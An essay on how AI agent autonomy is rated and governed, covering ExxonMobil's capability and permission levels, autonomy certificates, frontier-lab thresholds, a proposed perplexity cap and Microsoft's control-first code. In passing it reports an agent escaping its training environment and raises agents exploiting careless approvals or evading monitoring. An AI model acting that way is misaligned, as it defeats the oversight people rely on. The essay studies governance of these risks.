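One ExxonMobil agent looks after a platform that collects live sensor data from drilling. When a user asks it to find and fix gaps in the data, one part of the agent finds a gap, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and another starts a job to fill it. Each part would be C3 by itself, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole agent C4 because together the parts can get from a goal to a finished repair. A reviewer who looked at each part separately would miss that combined ability.

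ExxonMobil nonetheless keeps the agent at A3, so a person approves the important repairs. A bad repair can corrupt data that other programs depend on, or introduce errors that nobody notices. Zheng and colleagues think A3 is safe enough because people can check the results against the original data and reverse the repairs. That is reasonable, though people won't reverse an error they haven't noticed.

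ExxonMobil's other example is an assistant for oilfield engineers, who have to review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. The assistant is capable of C3 but may only give advice (A2). Its conclusions are hard to check, and if an engineer installs the wrong size of equipment down a well, the mistake can't be undone.

The two cases show that a company can rate an agent highly and still decide to supervise it. On a single scale, that decision could look like a failure to reach Level 4. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often either system made mistakes or what happened when people had less control, so it's unclear whether ExxonMobil chose the right levels.

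### Certificates that set a maximum

ExxonMobil's reviewers work for the company that wants to use the agents. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body set the limit instead, by issuing an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company.

A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. For a Level 3 certificate, for example, the developer would have to show that the agent reliably consults its user. The issuer would then run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask the developer to fix the agent or the case.

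The certificate covers one version of the agent in one setting. If the developer adds a tool that can edit a database, or moves the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, they have to renew the certificate, although a small change might get a quicker review. Most autonomy levels have no such renewal requirement; a car model, for example, keeps its level until the manufacturer decides to change it.

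Read literally, however, the proposal would require the least proof for the most autonomous agents, because an autonomy case has to show that an agent goes no higher than its level, and no agent can go higher than Level 5. Feng and colleagues do suggest testing the planning of Level 4 and 5 agents more rigorously, and they say an autonomy case could form part of a safety case, which argues that a system is safe in a particular setting. For the top levels, nearly all the evidence would have to come from the rest of the safety case.

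A certificate also can't guarantee that the user will review the agent's requests carefully. A Level 4 agent asks for approval, but a bored user may approve everything, which makes it a Level 5 agent in practice. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent with bad goals could take advantage of this.

### Levels that bring duties

Some AI companies have already published safety frameworks with thresholds at which a more capable model requires more work from its developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, a developer lists in advance the abilities that would be intolerably dangerous without enough safeguards, such as helping people who have basic technical training build and use biological weapons. The developer then tests its models for those abilities and uses the results to decide whether to continue developing a model or release it.

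Some of the thresholds are about autonomy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "advanced autonomy" and "loss of control" alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The framework grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI labs made in May 2024. Feng and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2024 policy associated even low-level autonomous abilities with significantly higher risk.

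On these scales, a higher level means greater danger and stricter safeguards, much as higher-numbered biology laboratories have more locks and protective suits because they handle more dangerous germs. A company that announces it has reached a higher level gains little beyond some publicity about how powerful its model is, and it has to pay for the safeguards.

An AI company that would have to delay a release if its model reached a threshold has a reason to find that the model falls just short. A telecom operator that has promised Level 4 has the opposite incentive, to score itself too high. Both scales need outside testers, who have to check for scores that are too low in AI and too high in telecoms.

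Feng and colleagues also object to how these frameworks test for danger. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself, while another can do so only if a user clicks "approve" once. A test of whether an agent succeeds alone would count only the first as dangerous, although their risks are similar. Testers therefore need to measure how little human help an agent needs, including whether it needs any.

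### A limit on how smart AI may get

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a stronger proposal, that AI labs agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where that threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

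They did suggest a way to measure progress. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. If the model always gives the right word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely words. If it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity.

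Perplexity measures a model's capability, not how much autonomy it is allowed. A lab could stay within a perplexity limit and still let its model run unsupervised for a month, while a model beyond the limit would break the rule even if a person approved everything it did. The limit might help keep people in control, since a weaker model is probably easier to monitor, but someone would still have to decide what the model may do.

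Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but thought a limit based on perplexity had three drawbacks.

One problem with limiting perplexity is that it covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and it can improve a great deal without predicting text any better. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity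 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

A company could also make its perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that can never produce the letter Z gives zero probability to every word containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

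Kaplan still worries that a safety limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. If he is right, the limit could make AI more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

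In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would get around the limit by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading labs' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to those models, especially since labs under a cap would put more work into everything else.

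Halving the speed would still be a large effect, and Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal despite its faults. They would also limit research into more efficient training and have a reasonable outside party judge whether labs comply. Kaplan wants to track a finished model's general ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Putting control first

Microsoft starts from human control instead of a capability score. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its models and asked for public comment. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the draft's aim as keeping people in meaningful control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the draft a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under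 Human Control* (2026).

A company that wants to keep people in control could weigh control against other merits or put it ahead of them all. Suppose it scores agents out of ten for human control and for getting work done, then adds the two scores. An agent with 4 for control and 10 for work beats one with 8 and 5, so enough productivity can make up for less control. If control comes first, the second agent wins however much work the first one does.

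Strictly putting control first is too severe, because it would give up any amount of useful work for the slightest gain in control. A company would probably have to decide how much control is enough and then choose the most useful agent that meets that standard. Microsoft intends its code to guide model development from 2027, so it is too early to tell how its models will behave when control and usefulness conflict.

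### When the gate becomes the prize

All of these schemes could encourage the increases in autonomy they are meant to restrain. If a company has to pass a test before it can give a system more autonomy, passing becomes something to celebrate, and the next test becomes the obvious thing to work on. Telecom operators already treat TM Forum's outside validations this way, although the validations were meant to stop operators from exaggerating.

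The proposals also show signs of treating the top level as the goal. Zheng and colleagues write that the gap between an agent's C and A numbers "is not a deficiency", but they also describe how a company could build confidence and "advance" from A2 to A3. They say the oilfield assistant was designed for "incremental autonomy advancement". Their names for the capability levels include "junior operator", "senior operator" and "plant manager", and most people would expect a good senior operator to be promoted eventually.

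OpenAI has the same difficulty. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so each limit applies only until the safeguards are ready. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that holds a lab back for a year matters even if the lab eventually passes it. Altman and Brockman also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, though they don't say what would make them stop for good.

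Waiting can also make it more tempting to go on. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers behind a limit keep finding better methods that they aren't allowed to use in full. If these methods doubled training efficiency every year, a lab that had waited three years could get eight times as much out of the same computers when it crossed the limit. Something similar could happen with permission, since each better model makes the gap between C and A look more wasteful.

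Still, a test doesn't have to lead to the next one. Many teenagers are proud of their driving licence, but hardly anyone with a car licence feels they ought to go on to articulated lorries; people get a lorry licence if they need to drive a lorry. In judo, by contrast, a student with a green belt is generally expected to work toward a blue one, since the belts exist to mark progress. A certificate will be more like a licence than a belt if it covers a particular job and the holder has to show a need for it.

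It may even be useful for companies to want the certificate, if the only way to get it is to build a reliable way to undo an agent's mistakes. Problems arise when companies can qualify by removing a person, or when they use the certificate as a reason to remove a person from a job that was going well.

Outsiders could check whether a company treats the top level as the goal by counting how often it lowers permissions. If it raises 40 permissions in two years and lowers none, it probably does, regardless of its stated policy. If it also lowers 15, its reviewers are evidently willing to reduce autonomy that agents already have. Zheng and colleagues allow for reductions but don't report any, though two examples are too few to expect one.

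### One coding agent, described twice

The following example is an illustration, and the figures are invented. An online shop has an AI agent that repairs faults in its software, releases new versions of the website and sometimes changes the customer database. It mostly works alone and asks for approval of important steps, so on Feng and colleagues' scale a reviewer would probably call it Level 4. A fuller description might look like this:

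| | Repairing faults | Releasing a new version | Changing customer records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | Saves its repairs to a separate copy of the code without asking | Prepares the release, but a programmer approves it | Suggests the change, but an engineer makes it |
| Reversibility | Complete, within minutes | Good, but customers may see errors first | Poor; anything since the last nightly backup is lost |
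| Supervision | A programmer checks one repair in ten | A programmer reads every change | An engineer tests every change on a copy |
| Evidence | 400 repairs, 6 of them faulty | 60 releases, 2 of them withdrawn | 12 suggestions, none of them faulty |
| When to reduce its autonomy | More than 5 faulty repairs in 100: it must ask first | A fault that customers find before staff do: it may only suggest releases | An attempt to read records it doesn't need: it loses access |

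The two descriptions would lead to some different decisions:

| Decision | If the agent is "Level 4" | With the fuller description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to improve next | Remove the approvals, to reach Level 5 | Back up the database every hour |
| What to do when a better model comes out | Consider a higher level | Keep the permissions and collect new evidence |
| What to do after a bad release | Lower the whole agent's level, or do nothing | Restrict releases and leave repairs alone |
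| Whether to check repairs | Not clear from the level | Check one in ten |

The database has the best record in the table, with no mistakes at all, so a manager might think it is the safest place to remove the engineer. But twelve is a very small number. If an agent makes a serious mistake with probability p each time, the number of clean attempts needed to be reasonably sure that its error rate is below p is

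n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p),

where 0.05 is the chance that an agent with an error rate of p would get through all n attempts without a mistake. For p = 1%, n is 299. The shop's twelve clean suggestions rule out only an error rate above about 22%. If it changes the database three times a month, it would need more than eight years to collect 299 attempts, and by then it would have replaced the model many times.

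The shop could instead test the agent on a copy of the database, which would be much quicker but only as informative as the copy is realistic. Or it could leave the engineer in place, since three approvals a month take only a few minutes. A single level hides this option because it makes the approvals look like the last obstacle to Level 5.

Many decisions would be the same under either description. The shop would still buy the agent and would probably still let it repair faults without asking. A sensible manager might also reach all the decisions in the right-hand column without writing anything down. The fuller description is most useful when the decision-maker doesn't know the system well or is under pressure to report a higher number.

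Companies could publish some of this information about themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives separate figures for the share of the company's AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Readers can therefore see whether oversight keeps up as AI does more of the work, which they couldn't see from a single combined level.

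### Rules for anyone writing a scale

Most of the failures in earlier taxonomies suggest a fairly specific precaution:

- Give permission for a task, and don't give a whole machine one level. The Defense Science Board thought that planning by single levels had led programmers to neglect operators' displays.
- Record capability and permission separately. J3016 lets a company call a prototype Level 4 while it still needs a test driver.
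- Don't give marks for leaving people out. TM Forum's questionnaire does, however well the people do their part.
- Ask for the most evidence where people will supervise least, and have somebody check it who doesn't profit from the result. Telecom operators began by scoring themselves, which made it easy to exaggerate.
- Let evidence count only for the version and conditions it came from. Waymo's good record on city streets didn't carry over to freeways.
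- Decide beforehand what will reduce a system's autonomy. OpenAI had to pause training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. A plan made only of higher levels is no help on a day like that.
- Don't let one number decide. A limit on perplexity alone would have held back GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

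Nobody has tested these rules together, and some would take a lot of work to follow. A company that updates its agents weekly would struggle to collect fresh evidence for every new version, so it might have to do this only for tasks where a mistake is hard to undo. Other rules would take very little work. For example, TM Forum could stop giving marks for leaving people out by changing its questionnaire to ask how quickly and how well an operator repairs faults, whether people or machines do the repairs.
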